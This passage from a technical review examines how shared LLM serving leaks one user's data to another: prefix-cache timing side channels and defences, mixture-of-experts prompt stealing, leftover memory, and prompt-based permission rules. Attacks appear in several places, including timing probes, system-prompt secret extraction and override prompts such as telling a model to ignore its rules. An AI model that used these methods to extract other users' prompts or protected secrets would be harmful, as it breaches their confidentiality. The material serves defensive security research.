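The most direct defence is a separate cache for each user. A clerk's request then can't reuse a planner's blocks, so guessing the planner's text correctly saves no time. How much shared work is lost depends on how often different users' prompts start with the same text. Chu and colleagues found that between 9% and 63% of cached text was reusable across users in three datasets. The headquarters needs only one cache per domain, though, so the thousand clerks can share theirs. The server would process a common system prompt twice instead of a thousand times, so the extra computation should be much less than in published tests, which separate every user. But the clerks could still use response times to test guesses about one another's prompts.

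Addagada's system, KVGov, achieves the same separation inside a single cache by adding a principal's identity to the keys. The server keeps a secret $K$ and uses it to compute a value called a salt for each principal $p$:

$\sigma_p = \text{HMAC}_K(p)$, and then $h_0 = H(\sigma_p \parallel \text{tokens}_{0..B-1})$.

HMAC is a standard hash that requires a secret, and the symbol $\parallel$ joins the salt to the text. The first key now differs between principals, so all later keys in the chain differ too. A clerk can't compute a planner's salt without $K$. The method doesn't work for a semantic cache, because a salt doesn't make two questions less similar.

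To recover some of the savings, Addagada proposes adding the salt only where users' prompts start to differ. With 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, the first token of the response would take an estimated 41 milliseconds, keeping about 93% of the benefit of full sharing. That estimate is an extrapolation, and current engines don't offer the setting the proposal requires. Addagada argues that no one can tell users apart by a template they all use. But if only the planners use a template, a clerk who obtained a copy could test whether the planners had been working with it.

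Chu and colleagues' SafeKV shares only text that it classifies as harmless. Every new block starts as private to its creator. Fixed rules then look for patterns such as email addresses, a small classifier checks for less obvious personal information, and a large model handles the uncertain cases. Blocks that pass become available to everyone, and a monitor makes them private again if it detects suspicious reuse. Sharing can still leak information if a block is misclassified, or if the text is harmless but its use is sensitive. For example, the fact that a planner consulted a public manual on the port yesterday might be secret.

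CacheSolidarity, from Pennas and colleagues, records which user created each cached block and doesn't judge the text. The first time another user reuses a block, the system allows it at full speed but flags the block. After that, it recomputes any later blocks that a user would otherwise reuse from someone else. Pennas and colleagues prove a form of non-interference, meaning that the attacker's pattern of cache hits and misses doesn't depend on what other users' blocks contain. The theorem doesn't cover secrets in the first block of a prompt or an attacker whose first guess is correct.

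Yan and Zhang's Mirage keeps everything in the shared cache but disguises the timing. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. By default, the first passes without delay. If the user tries more in quick succession, Mirage holds back every answer to prompts with that opening until a new prompt of the same length would normally have produced one. It delays all the tokens in an answer by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay natural. The guarantee depends on several things, including recognizing sensitive openings correctly and estimating accurately how long new text takes.

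Mirage relies on attackers needing many guesses, but the brigade's timetable leaves only twelve months to guess from. If all are equally likely, the single free guess is right one time in twelve. Mirage also keeps a separate count for each authenticated user, so twelve clerks working together could apparently test every month.

The speeds in the table come from each system's designers, except those for separate caches, which Chu and colleagues and Yan and Zhang measured. The leakage figures for separate caches, SafeKV and Mirage come from Yan and Zhang's tests.

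| Defence | Measured cost or gain | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per user | First token 2% to 39% later than with a shared cache in one set of tests, and 44% to 46% later in another | 0% to 1.0% of secrets recovered |
| KVGov | About 0.001 milliseconds per request to compute the salt, plus the loss of sharing between users | 0% in simulation |
| SafeKV | Up to 41% less first-token overhead than separate caches, and up to 2.66 times the throughput | 0% to 2.0% of secrets recovered |
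| CacheSolidarity | Up to 30% lower latency than separate caches | 1.5% to 5.0% of prompts recoverable on the first guess |
| Mirage | First token within 1.5% of the undefended time for public text, but 418 instead of 150 milliseconds for text under attack | 0% to 0.4% of secrets recovered |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different models, workloads and attacks. KVGov's zero is built into its simulation, as Addagada acknowledges, because a salted key can never match another user's. Yan and Zhang tested a similar salting scheme on a real engine and also recovered nothing. Their results for separate caches are close to what an attacker could get by guessing, so a figure such as 0.5% doesn't necessarily indicate a leak.

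Mirage leaves a small signal. Yan and Zhang trained a classifier on repeated first-token times to tell new text from cached text, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Their classifiers that used every token's arrival time scored between 0.53 and 0.63.

### Why hiding the fast answer isn't enough

All of these tests looked for the leak in the speed or order of the answers to the attacker's guesses. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) examines what happens to the processor time that a cache hit saves. A typical engine works in steps, each processing up to a fixed number of tokens, for example 2,048, from requests in order of arrival. It starts the next step immediately if more work is waiting. When 1,024 of a request's tokens are in the cache, everything behind it in the queue moves up by 1,024 tokens.

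When cached text lets the model finish one request sooner, the requests queued behind it also finish sooner. In one of Sun and Xiao's experiments, 16 requests were waiting behind a request with 1,024 cached tokens, and each finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier than when that text was not cached. A provider can hold back the answer to an attacker's guess, but if the guessed text is cached, the answers to the attacker's other, harmless requests still arrive early.

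Sun and Xiao report each attack's advantage, which is the probability that the attacker says "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability of saying so when it isn't. The advantage is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. They loaded a vLLM server with recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, up to half of the server's capacity, and tested for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Timing its own neighbouring requests gave the attacker an advantage of at least 0.98 after a single guess. Under the same load, timing the guess itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for the 1,024-token text.

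This casts doubt on a CacheSolidarity feature that saves time by switching off the system's protection when cached and new requests take about equally long, for instance on a busy server. Sun and Xiao's measurements show that, in those conditions, the attacker may still be able to detect a cache hit through other requests.

In a test with CacheSolidarity's protection always on, the attacker detected the first reuse with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags were a second leak, because a planner's request can set a flag that determines how much of a later request the server must recompute. By measuring the amount recomputed, the attacker could detect the planner's text with an advantage of at least 0.97.

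Random delays would have to be unreasonably long to solve the problem. Addagada's simulation suggested that random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds would almost stop PromptPeek, but it modelled the attack as a comparison of response times rather than of the order in which answers return. With the same noise, Sun and Xiao's attacker kept an advantage of about 0.99 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, the provider would have to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length and arrangement of the requests.

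Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, but their argument seems to apply to it. Mirage delays answers only to prompts whose openings are already under attack, and leaves the processor free for other requests. Yan and Zhang count this as an advantage, because on a busy server Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches did. But the attacker's neighbouring requests would also benefit from the freed time, which would reveal the hit.

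The attack only tests whether somebody recently sent a text that the attacker already has in full, and doesn't reconstruct unknown text. Under load, Sun and Xiao's settings work only for cached stretches of at least about 144 tokens, so a clerk could test for a whole planning document more easily than for a single changed word near its end. The attacker also needs a moment when few other requests arrive. Short texts are harder to detect on servers that process more tokens per step, and at high load the planners' text may drop out of the cache before the clerk can test for it. Sun and Xiao ran all their experiments on their own servers, so the results don't show how any commercial service would perform.

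A positive result can also mislead an attacker who tests many candidates. In the runs at up to half capacity, the attacker wrongly reported a hit in 1 of 782 trials, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.61%. If only one candidate in a thousand is in the cache, a positive result might be right as little as 14% of the time.

Even so, knowing which public text somebody used can be informative. In another experiment, a victim asked questions of an assistant that searched 48 Wikipedia articles and added the relevant passages to the prompt. The attacker knew when the victim was asking and had four candidate passages. The attacker tried to identify which one the assistant had retrieved first, and succeeded in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, against 25% by chance. SafeKV could reasonably classify all of those passages as harmless.

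### The most that sharing can save

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit on any scheme that tries to keep the speed of sharing while hiding cache hits. Under perfect secrecy, nothing the clerks can observe depends on whether the planners have sent a certain text. The clerks can observe response times, so the planners' text can't make their requests any faster, and they gain nothing from sharing.

If the provider tolerates some leakage, the gain can grow only in proportion to it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest advantage that the provider allows an attacker, $k$ the number of other accounts that have sent the text, and $R$ the range of the benefit, such as the longest possible wait. The average gain from those accounts' text is then at most

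$R \times k \times \varepsilon$.

If waits are at most 1,000 milliseconds, there are five other accounts and the advantage is 0.01, sharing can save a user at most 50 milliseconds on average. The theorem assumes that users stay within ordinary rate limits and that the other accounts don't reveal their text through their later behaviour. It holds no matter how the provider uses its knowledge of who sent what.

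Spreading requests over several servers doesn't avoid the trade-off. If each of $N$ servers has its own cache and each request goes to a random one, a single guess has a $1/N$ chance of reaching the server with the planner's text. An honest user who wants to reuse the text has the same $1/N$ chance, so adding servers reduces the saving along with the leak.

The provider can still save electricity by skipping repeated work, even if it hides the time saved from customers. Sun and Xiao describe a server that does this by releasing every answer when a server without sharing between accounts would have released it, leaving the processor idle until then. This achieves zero leakage in theory, but it requires exact timers, a single server, and calculations whose results don't change with the size of the batch. Providers also know only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so they must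 add a small safety margin to every step that might contain a hit. On a busy server where every step might contain one, the margins add up to the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how well the provider can predict the duration of a step. They keep adding up whether or not further hits occur.

Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group that needs isolation. In their model, separate salts leak nothing but prevent reuse between groups, and no method of hiding the timing can recover that reuse without leaking information.

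### Where providers separate their caches

Most large providers already separate their customers' caches, but they draw the boundary in different places. Pennas and colleagues compiled the following overview:

| Service | Who shares a cache | How long text stays in it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Everyone in an organisation | 5 to 60 minutes |
| Anthropic | Everyone in a workspace | The session only |
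| Azure OpenAI | Everyone under a subscription | Not disclosed |
| Amazon Bedrock | Everyone in an account or organisation | 5 minutes |
| Google Vertex AI | Everyone in a project | 1 minute to 30 days |
| vLLM, default settings | Everyone on the server | No fixed limit |

Anthropic recently moved its boundary from the organisation to the workspace. Storage times change too. Sun and Xiao, who consulted OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation in late October 2026, give a range of about five minutes to 24 hours, which is longer than the table suggests. Longer storage allows customers more reuse but also gives an attacker more time to test guesses.

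These boundaries protect rival companies from each other, but planners and clerks work for the same organisation. If the headquarters bought OpenAI's ordinary service under one organisation account, both groups would share a cache. With Anthropic, it could put them in separate workspaces. Companies that resell access to a model can remove the separation between their customers by sending all requests through one account. Sun and Xiao report seeing this in live services.

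An operator running vLLM can choose the boundary freely. After the timing leak was disclosed as the vulnerability CVE-2025-46570, vLLM's developers added an optional salt for each request. Planners and clerks log in to the headquarters application, so it can attach a different secret salt for each domain. If it omits the salt, vLLM shares text between the domains again.

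## What else do requests share on the server?

Giving each domain its own cache salt stops the planners' text from speeding up the clerks' requests. But both groups' requests still run in the same batches, leave data in the same memory, and rely on the same program to return each answer to the right person.

### How a busy server changes an answer

Rounding can change a word of an answer. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits, and the score of a candidate word is the sum of eight numbers: 100 followed by seven 0.4s. Adding from left to right, the processor gets 100.4, rounds it to 100, and repeats this at every step, so the total is 100. If it instead adds each half of the list separately, the first half comes to 100 and the second to 1.6, and their sum of 101.6 rounds to 102. A rival word that scores 101 either way would win only under the first method.

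*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the method depends on the batch. When a request runs alone, the software splits its sums between processor units that would otherwise be idle. When several requests run together, every unit has enough work, so each sum can stay in one piece. The answer to a clerk's question might therefore contain a different word depending on whether the planners are using the server at the same time.

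Real processors keep more digits, so the rounding rarely changes any particular word, but a long answer has many words it could change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The server always picked the most probable token, so no random seed was involved, yet it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

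Thinking Machines Lab doesn't regard this as information leaking between requests, because the difference comes from the batch's size, not from what the other requests contain. It is right that the planners' text never enters the clerk's computation. But the effect still violates non-interference, because replaying the day without the planners could change the clerk's answers. By sending the same prompt repeatedly, a clerk could perhaps estimate how busy the planners were, although queue delays probably reveal that more clearly. More seriously, a malicious program in the planners' domain could use the effect as a covert channel, which might work even if the operator hid all timing differences.

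### When tokens compete for a place

In some models, the content of other requests can also affect an answer. A mixture-of-experts model has several sub-networks, called experts, in each of many layers, and sends each token through only a few of them to save computation. Some designs limit how many tokens from a batch each expert can process, and a token that doesn't get a slot skips that expert. If a planner's token ranks above a clerk's, it can take the last open slot and change the clerk's answer.

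Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed in a toy experiment that one user could exploit such limits to alter or degrade other users' results. Later that year, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used the same competition to read another user's text. They studied a design in which each expert picks its preferred tokens from the whole batch, up to

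$K = B \times L \times \gamma / N$,

where $B$ is the number of requests, $L$ their length in tokens, $N$ the number of experts and $\gamma$ the average number of experts per token. With 32 requests of 40 tokens, 8 experts and $\gamma = 1$, each expert takes 160 tokens. If the attacker's guess is the same as the victim's hidden token, the two rank equally. When they compete for the last place, their order in the batch decides which one gets it, and the attacker can detect this in the model's output.

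The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words, using up to about 100 requests per letter, but under very favourable conditions. The attackers had their own copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could repeatedly get the victim's message into the same batch as theirs. The model was only the first two layers of Mixtral, an open model that Yona and colleagues had modified to use this design, and the words contained only lowercase letters. Yona and colleagues considered the attack infeasible against real systems at the time. An operator can prevent it between domains by never putting planners' and clerks' requests in the same batch, though this makes the server somewhat less efficient.

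### Making answers independent of the batch

Kernels are the small programs that run on a graphics processor. Engineers can make them batch-invariant, so that they always add a request's numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical with such kernels, but the kernels are slower. In another test by Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers, and Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% on larger models.

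A single request that needs a reproducible answer can slow down its whole batch, because every request in the batch then has to use the slower kernels. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a server produces 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests, but only about 415 if one of the eleven needs a reproducible answer. *LLM-42* proposes generating tokens at full speed, checking them periodically with a slower, fixed method, and going back whenever the two disagree.

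CoRun keeps the fast kernels and controls the shape of the batch instead. With most kernels, a request gets the same result in any position, provided that the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone and then generates the answers in batches of fixed size, 256 in the tests, with dummy tokens in the empty places. Each request also has its own random numbers. The resulting guarantee is

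$Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C', p', a')$,

where $Y$ is the answer to prompt $x$ with seed $s$, $C$ is the set of other requests, $p$ is the position in the batch and $a$ is the order of arrival. The answer stays the same however the last three change, as long as the model, settings, hardware and software don't. This is very close to the two-run equation for isolated domains, but for requests that share a batch.

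Zhao and colleagues proved the guarantee token by token and ran a small test on three models. Each model answered 32 prompts in at most eight tokens each, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32, and every token and its probability matched. CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels. This advantage disappears on a lightly loaded server, where most of the batch is padding. CoRun's designers intended it for large offline jobs rather than chat.

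The proof assumes that one request's values never enter another's computation, so it wouldn't cover a model in which tokens from different requests compete for experts. It also covers only the words of the answer, not when they arrive. Because CoRun processes prompts one at a time, a clerk whose request arrives just after a planner's long one has to wait until the planner's prompt has been processed, and the delay may reveal roughly how long that prompt was.

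### What stays behind after a request

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested what happens to users' text in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on one's own computer. They used four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and put a unique random identifier in each prompt so they could recognise any later copy.

In one experiment, two tenants, each with its own valid password (API key), shared a server process. The operator had switched on an optional feature that saves the state of a conversation and restores it later. The first tenant saved a conversation containing a secret, and the second asked the server to restore it. The server did so in all 200 trials, because it checked that the second tenant had a valid key but not that the conversation belonged to that tenant.

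The second tenant then asked the model to continue the conversation, and the secret appeared in 126 of the 200 answers. It appeared in all 50 answers from Gemma, all 50 from Qwen, 25 of 50 from Nemotron and 1 of 50 from Phi-4. Phi-4's low rate is not reassuring, because the other tenant's conversation had already been loaded every time. An ownership check in the server would fix the problem equally well for every model.

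Text also stayed in the server's memory after the answers were complete. After a single request, Ibrahim and colleagues found 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt. After twelve tenants had used the same process one after another, memory still held prompts from eleven of them, 110 copies in total. The program copies a prompt several times while it unpacks the request and fits the text into the model's template. When it no longer needs a copy, it marks the memory as free but doesn't necessarily overwrite it.

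A clerk who can only send requests over the network can't read that memory without exploiting another flaw. The danger comes from other software on the same machine, such as a browser extension running under the same user account.

Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the KV cache and some of the other places where the program keeps prompts. This reduced the number of copies from 110 to 78 and the readable text from about 10.8 to 3.4 megabytes, but they could still recover text from eleven of the twelve tenants because the patch missed some of the copies. Clearing the KV cache changed response times by less than 0.6%. Running part of the model on a graphics processor didn't solve the problem either, because the prompt still passes through the computer's main memory.

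Shutting down the server process was more effective. After a shutdown, the researchers found no copies in the memory areas they examined, although they couldn't establish that the computer had physically erased them. For the headquarters, this favours running a separate server process for each domain, or restarting a shared one each time it switches domains.

A restart doesn't remove text that another program wrote to disk. Under the tested default settings, LM Studio, a desktop application for running models, stored prompts in a readable log, where the researchers could still find them days later. After they turned off logging of sensitive data, new prompts no longer appeared in the files they checked.

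### When software returns the wrong user's data

Users can also receive each other's data without anyone attacking the server. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT's caching system let some users see the titles and histories of other people's chats. OpenAI temporarily took the service offline to fix it (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Here is a GIFT*).

A fault in the serving engine can also mix up users inside the model's computation. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this by exploiting a known vulnerability in an older version of vLLM. They replaced the function that finds a request's KV cache with one that always returned the first request's cache. When two users introduced themselves at the same time, one as Alice and one as Bob, the model greeted both as Alice. The weights and kernels were working normally, but the kernels had received the wrong memory addresses. An accidental bug in that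 function could have the same effect.

Such mistakes are hard to rule out because the software is large and changes constantly. Shi and colleagues count 146,000 lines of code in vLLM, 31 published vulnerabilities and about 7,500 changes in a year.

### Tracking who owns the data

GIFT, proposed by Shi and colleagues, is meant to keep users' data apart even if the serving engine is faulty or under an attacker's control. The engine mostly routes data and schedules its processing, and doesn't need to read the text. Each user's device therefore encrypts the prompt with that user's key, and the engine handles only encrypted tokens. A small trusted program called the monitor, which runs in a separate virtual machine, controls the graphics processors and decrypts the tokens just before they go to the processors. Any prompts left in the engine's memory are unreadable without the key.

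The monitor labels each section of the graphics processor's memory with the user who owns it. Sections that hold the weights get a special label that marks them as common to everyone. A section might be one row of a table of intermediate results or one block of the KV cache, so the monitor doesn't need a label for every number.

Labels spread according to rules that developers write in advance for each type of kernel. For a kernel that adds a list of weights to every row of a table, the rule checks that the list has the label for weights, then gives each row of the result the same owner as the corresponding input row. The monitor applies the rule before it starts the kernel and refuses to run it if any row would combine two users' data. In the Alice and Bob case, the monitor would stop the computation as soon as the engine tried to use Alice's cache for Bob's answer.

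The monitor also blocks reads from memory that has no current owner, so a new request can't read data that an earlier one left on the graphics processor. When an answer is ready, the monitor encrypts it with the owner's key. If a fault then sends a planner's answer to a clerk, the clerk can't read it.

GIFT is stricter than Denning's lattice because it has no combined class such as AB and forbids any computation that would need one. It also has no ordering of owners, so it would stop the planners from using the clerks' data directly, even though that flow is harmless.

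GIFT reduced throughput by at most 4.1% on vLLM and 2.3% on another engine, DistServe. The slowdown is small because the monitor checks labels on the CPU while the GPU is still running earlier kernels. A version that also uses special hardware to protect data from the cloud provider reduced throughput by up to 10.7%.

These figures may understate the overhead for services that depend on prefix caching. GIFT adds random bits to each token before encrypting it, so the same text is encrypted differently each time and the engine apparently can't detect a repeated opening. Shi and colleagues don't list prefix caching among the features they switched on in their tests.

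The protection depends on the rules being correct. Developers write them partly by hand, although a program checks them against the kernel's code. If the code isn't available, developers have to infer the rules from tests, which can miss a flow. The operator must also trust the monitor's 5,600 lines of code, the graphics processor's driver and, in the basic version, the software that separates the virtual machines.

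Shi and colleagues exclude side channels, so GIFT doesn't stop a clerk from learning about the planners through response times. It also can't detect rounding changes caused by batch size, because a clerk's row still contains only the clerk's data. And it can't determine what a text means or where it came from. If the application mistakenly puts the brigade's timetable into a clerk's prompt and encrypts it with the clerk's key, the monitor labels the timetable as the clerk's data and lets the model use it.

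## Can an instruction in the prompt keep information apart?

GIFT's monitor can't stop an application from putting the timetable into a clerk's prompt, and some applications do this on purpose. A shared assistant might load all the headquarters' information on this spring's railway bookings, add a line such as "the user is an uncleared clerk, so do not reveal movement dates", and rely on the model to withhold the timetable. The two-run proof then no longer applies, and whether the clerk learns the date depends on how the model behaves.

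### How a written rule differs from an access check

A database enforces its permissions with ordinary program code. Suppose an administrator lets the clerks' account read only the parts catalogue. When a clerk requests the timetable, the database checks the account against its list of permissions and returns an error before reading any rows, however the request is worded.

A language model has no such step, because the rule is just more tokens in the same context as the timetable. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) observes that models often use all the information available to them without recognising who may access it.

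Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, write down what a perfectly obedient model would do:

$P(y \mid x, r) = \begin{cases} P_{\text{answer}}(y \mid x, r) & \text{if } x \in A(r) \\ \delta_{\text{deny}}(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the output, $r$ the user's role and $A(r)$ the set of requests that the role may make. The distribution $\delta_{\text{deny}}$ puts all the probability on a refusal. An access check meets the second line's requirement exactly, but a model can only come close, because the standard formula for turning its scores into probabilities gives every token a chance above zero. A clerk can shift those chances by rewording the question or claiming to have a clearance.

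Refusals that reveal information, like the one about the port in March, also occur in tests. In a test from *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), the model MiMo had instructions to protect a secret code. The tester asked it to repeat a list of 26 short strings, one of which matched part of the code. In some runs, MiMo repeated 25 of them and explained that it had left out the other one because it overlapped with confidential information. This confirmed the tester's guess, even though MiMo hadn't printed the matching string. In other runs, it repeated the whole list or refused outright.

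### Secrets that shape a story

An answer can also reveal a secret without quoting it or refusing anything. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one written with a given word as its secret. Random guessing would be right half the time.

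No story contained its secret word, but the reader still picked correctly in 79% of trials for Llama 4 Maverick, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and for DeepSeek V3.2, 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for Grok 4. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 guesses to name the exact word and succeeded for 14 of Opus's 30 stories. Telling Opus to keep the word secret had no measurable effect, since the reader also picked correctly 78% of the time when the prompt didn't ask for secrecy.

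GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% and 45%, slightly but significantly below chance. The secret word still affected their stories, but it led the reader to choose the wrong word. A stronger instruction, to avoid every theme or image associated with the word, pushed most of the other models below chance as well. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at ninety miles an hour. Someone who knows that the model is avoiding a topic can reverse the guess. However, the stronger instruction made the exact word much harder to name. Across all seven models, the reader named only 2 of the 210 words, down from 45.

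Larger models leaked more. Holtzman and West found no detectable leak in Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, but with the 70-billion version the reader picked correctly 84% of the time. The type of text mattered too. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told much the same joke whatever the secret was, and five-paragraph essays leaked only with Llama 4. A clerk's request for a parts list therefore probably carries less risk than a request for a long, chatty letter to a supplier. But a clerk who wanted the date would have only twelve months to choose from, so the task is closer to picking between stories than to naming a word from the whole dictionary.

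### Applying a database's permissions

Permission rules are easier to test when every question has a definite right answer, so Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) used databases in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. Their models had to turn plain-English questions into SQL, the language of database queries, but only when the user had permission to see the answer.

The test cases use 233 databases from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases and questions. Each database has four roles. The first can read everything, the second can read only some of the tables, the third can read every table but only certain columns, and the fourth can read a few harmless tables and some aggregated figures. An ordinary program labelled each question "permit" if the data visible to the role could answer it and "deny" if not. This produced about 19,600 test cases from Spider and 35,800 from BIRD.

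Klisura and colleagues compared three designs. In the direct design, one model reads the question and the access policy, then either writes the query or answers "Access Denied". In the two-step design, one model writes the query without seeing the policy, and a second model, the verifier, checks which tables and columns the query uses. For the third, they trained adapters for two small models on examples of permitted and denied requests.

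They scored refusals by $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of refusals that were correct and recall $R$ is the share of forbidden queries that the system refused. A perfect system scores 1. The direct and two-step results below are for models given no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Spider: direct | Spider: two-step | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: direct | BIRD: two-step | BIRD: fine-tuned |
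|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | – | 0.701 | 0.852 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | – | 0.757 | 0.851 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |

The two-step scores are similar for all four models, apparently because GPT-4o-mini was the verifier each time. Mistral's large improvement is therefore weak evidence of how well Mistral itself handles permissions. Fine-tuning worked best on Spider, the source of the training examples, but was less effective than a verifier on BIRD's unfamiliar databases.

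For GPT-4o-mini on Spider, recall was 0.708 in the direct design and 0.862 in the two-step design. If recall has the meaning given above, the shares of forbidden queries that got through were

$1 - 0.708 = 29.2\%$ and $1 - 0.862 = 13.8\%$,

so the verifier stopped about half of the leaks.

This reading may be wrong, though. Klisura and colleagues don't give a formula for recall, and some of their other figures contradict the natural definition. In a test with long policies, the two-step design had a recall of 0.974, which should mean that only 2.6% of forbidden queries got through, but they report a leakage rate of 33.0%. The leakage figures for both GPT-4o-mini designs are consistent if precision and recall describe permissions instead of refusals. Recall of 0.708 would then mean that the direct design wrongly refused 29.2% of the allowed queries. The number of forbidden queries let through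 for each allowed one would be $R(1/P - 1)$, which is 0.068 for the direct design and 0.103 for the two-step design, so the verifier would have made leakage worse. Alternatively, recall may describe refusals, and the leakage column may count wrongful refusals by mistake. Klisura and colleagues write that verification reduces false permits, which supports the more favourable reading. Rerunning the published code should settle the question.

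Longer policies made every design less reliable. On BIRD, the policies averaged about 2,700 characters in the short group and 22,700 in the long one. Between those groups, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for the direct design, from 0.90 to 0.69 for the two-step design and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned Mistral. The 0.55 must contain an error, because F1 always lies between precision and recall, and this figure is higher than both values reported for the same test. A database's permission check, by contrast, doesn't become less accurate as the list of permissions grows.

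Mistral sometimes wrote "Access Denied" but still printed the forbidden query. In this experiment, a database with its own permissions could still have rejected that query, because the model had never seen the data. But when the timetable is already in the context and the model writes it into an answer, database permissions can't prevent the disclosure.

### Several permissions, many roles

Employees usually have more than one permission. In OrgAccess, a synthetic benchmark, the model reads an employee's permissions and a request, then decides whether to grant full access, partial access or none. Easy questions involve one permission, medium questions three and hard questions five. When Klisura and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on it, the direct design's average F1 over the three possible answers was 0.29 on easy questions, 0.23 on medium and 0.20 on hard. Adding a verifier raised these scores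 to 0.38, 0.29 and 0.25. On the medium and hard questions, the direct design scored zero for full access, so it practically never granted full access when it should have. Such a system would wrongly restrict the planners' access as well as fail to protect them.

Almheiri and colleagues trained models to learn an organisation's rules from examples, so the prompt needs to contain only the user's role. They invented two organisations with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive supervises everybody directly, and the other has four departments with managers. For one set of tests, they sorted a public collection of instructions into topics and assigned the topics to roles. They trained each model on 6,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 requests, half of them unauthorised. The unauthorised requests had the wrong role, a role that didn't exist or a garbled role name.

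On the public instructions, the best small classifier still granted 18% of unauthorised requests, and the best language model used as a classifier granted 20%. Models that wrote the answer themselves granted between 24% and 34%. The classifiers' results sometimes varied widely between training runs. One granted 58% on average, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, so retraining the same model could change it from fairly strict to very lax. Larger models weren't reliably better. As a classifier, Llama with 8 billion parameters granted 29% of unauthorised requests, compared with 20% for the 3-billion version.

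### Changing the computation for each permission

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that acts on the model's internal calculations instead of relying only on text. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers $h$, called its hidden state. The researchers first ran the same question with and without a permission rule in the prompt and measured the change in $h$. In Qwen2.5-7B, $h$ has 3,584 numbers, but 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these changes.

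PERMIT therefore learns a small set of directions, $R$, and adjusts the hidden state only along them:

$h' = h + \alpha R^{\top}(W_k R h + b_k - R h)$.

The product $Rh$ extracts the part of the hidden state relevant to permissions. $W_k$ and $b_k$ are small sets of numbers trained for permission $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The model's own weights stay the same. If the application sets $k$ from the clerk's login, the clerk can't change it by typing "I am a planner".

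Sun and colleagues ran the tests on about 16,000 documents from a simulated hospital. They used four roles, from doctors to logistics staff, and gave each role four levels of access. They measured how often an answer contained forbidden information and used an F1 score to measure how accurately it gave the information the user was allowed to have.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leakage | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: leakage | Qwen2.5-7B: F1 |
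|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rule | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rule in the system prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet, an earlier method that alters internal states | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| PERMIT (better of two versions) | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

The same kind of prompt rule worked fairly well on Llama and poorly on Qwen, so an operator can't assume that a rule tested on one model will work on another. Attacks widened the gap between methods. When Llama was told to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator, leakage rose to 14.0% with the prompt rule but only to 1.0% with PERMIT.

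Sun and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, and they warn that attackers who adapt to the method may find ways around it. The forbidden records remain in the context and still affect the hidden states. Setting $\alpha$ too low leaves noticeable leaks, while setting it too high also suppresses permitted information. PERMIT also needs training examples for each permission, whereas an administrator can write a new prompt rule in a minute.

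### Training models to rank instructions

A clerk who types "ignore the rule about dates" creates a conflict between two instructions. Developers train models to resolve such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by authority. In OpenAI's version, the system message ranks first, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and tool results.

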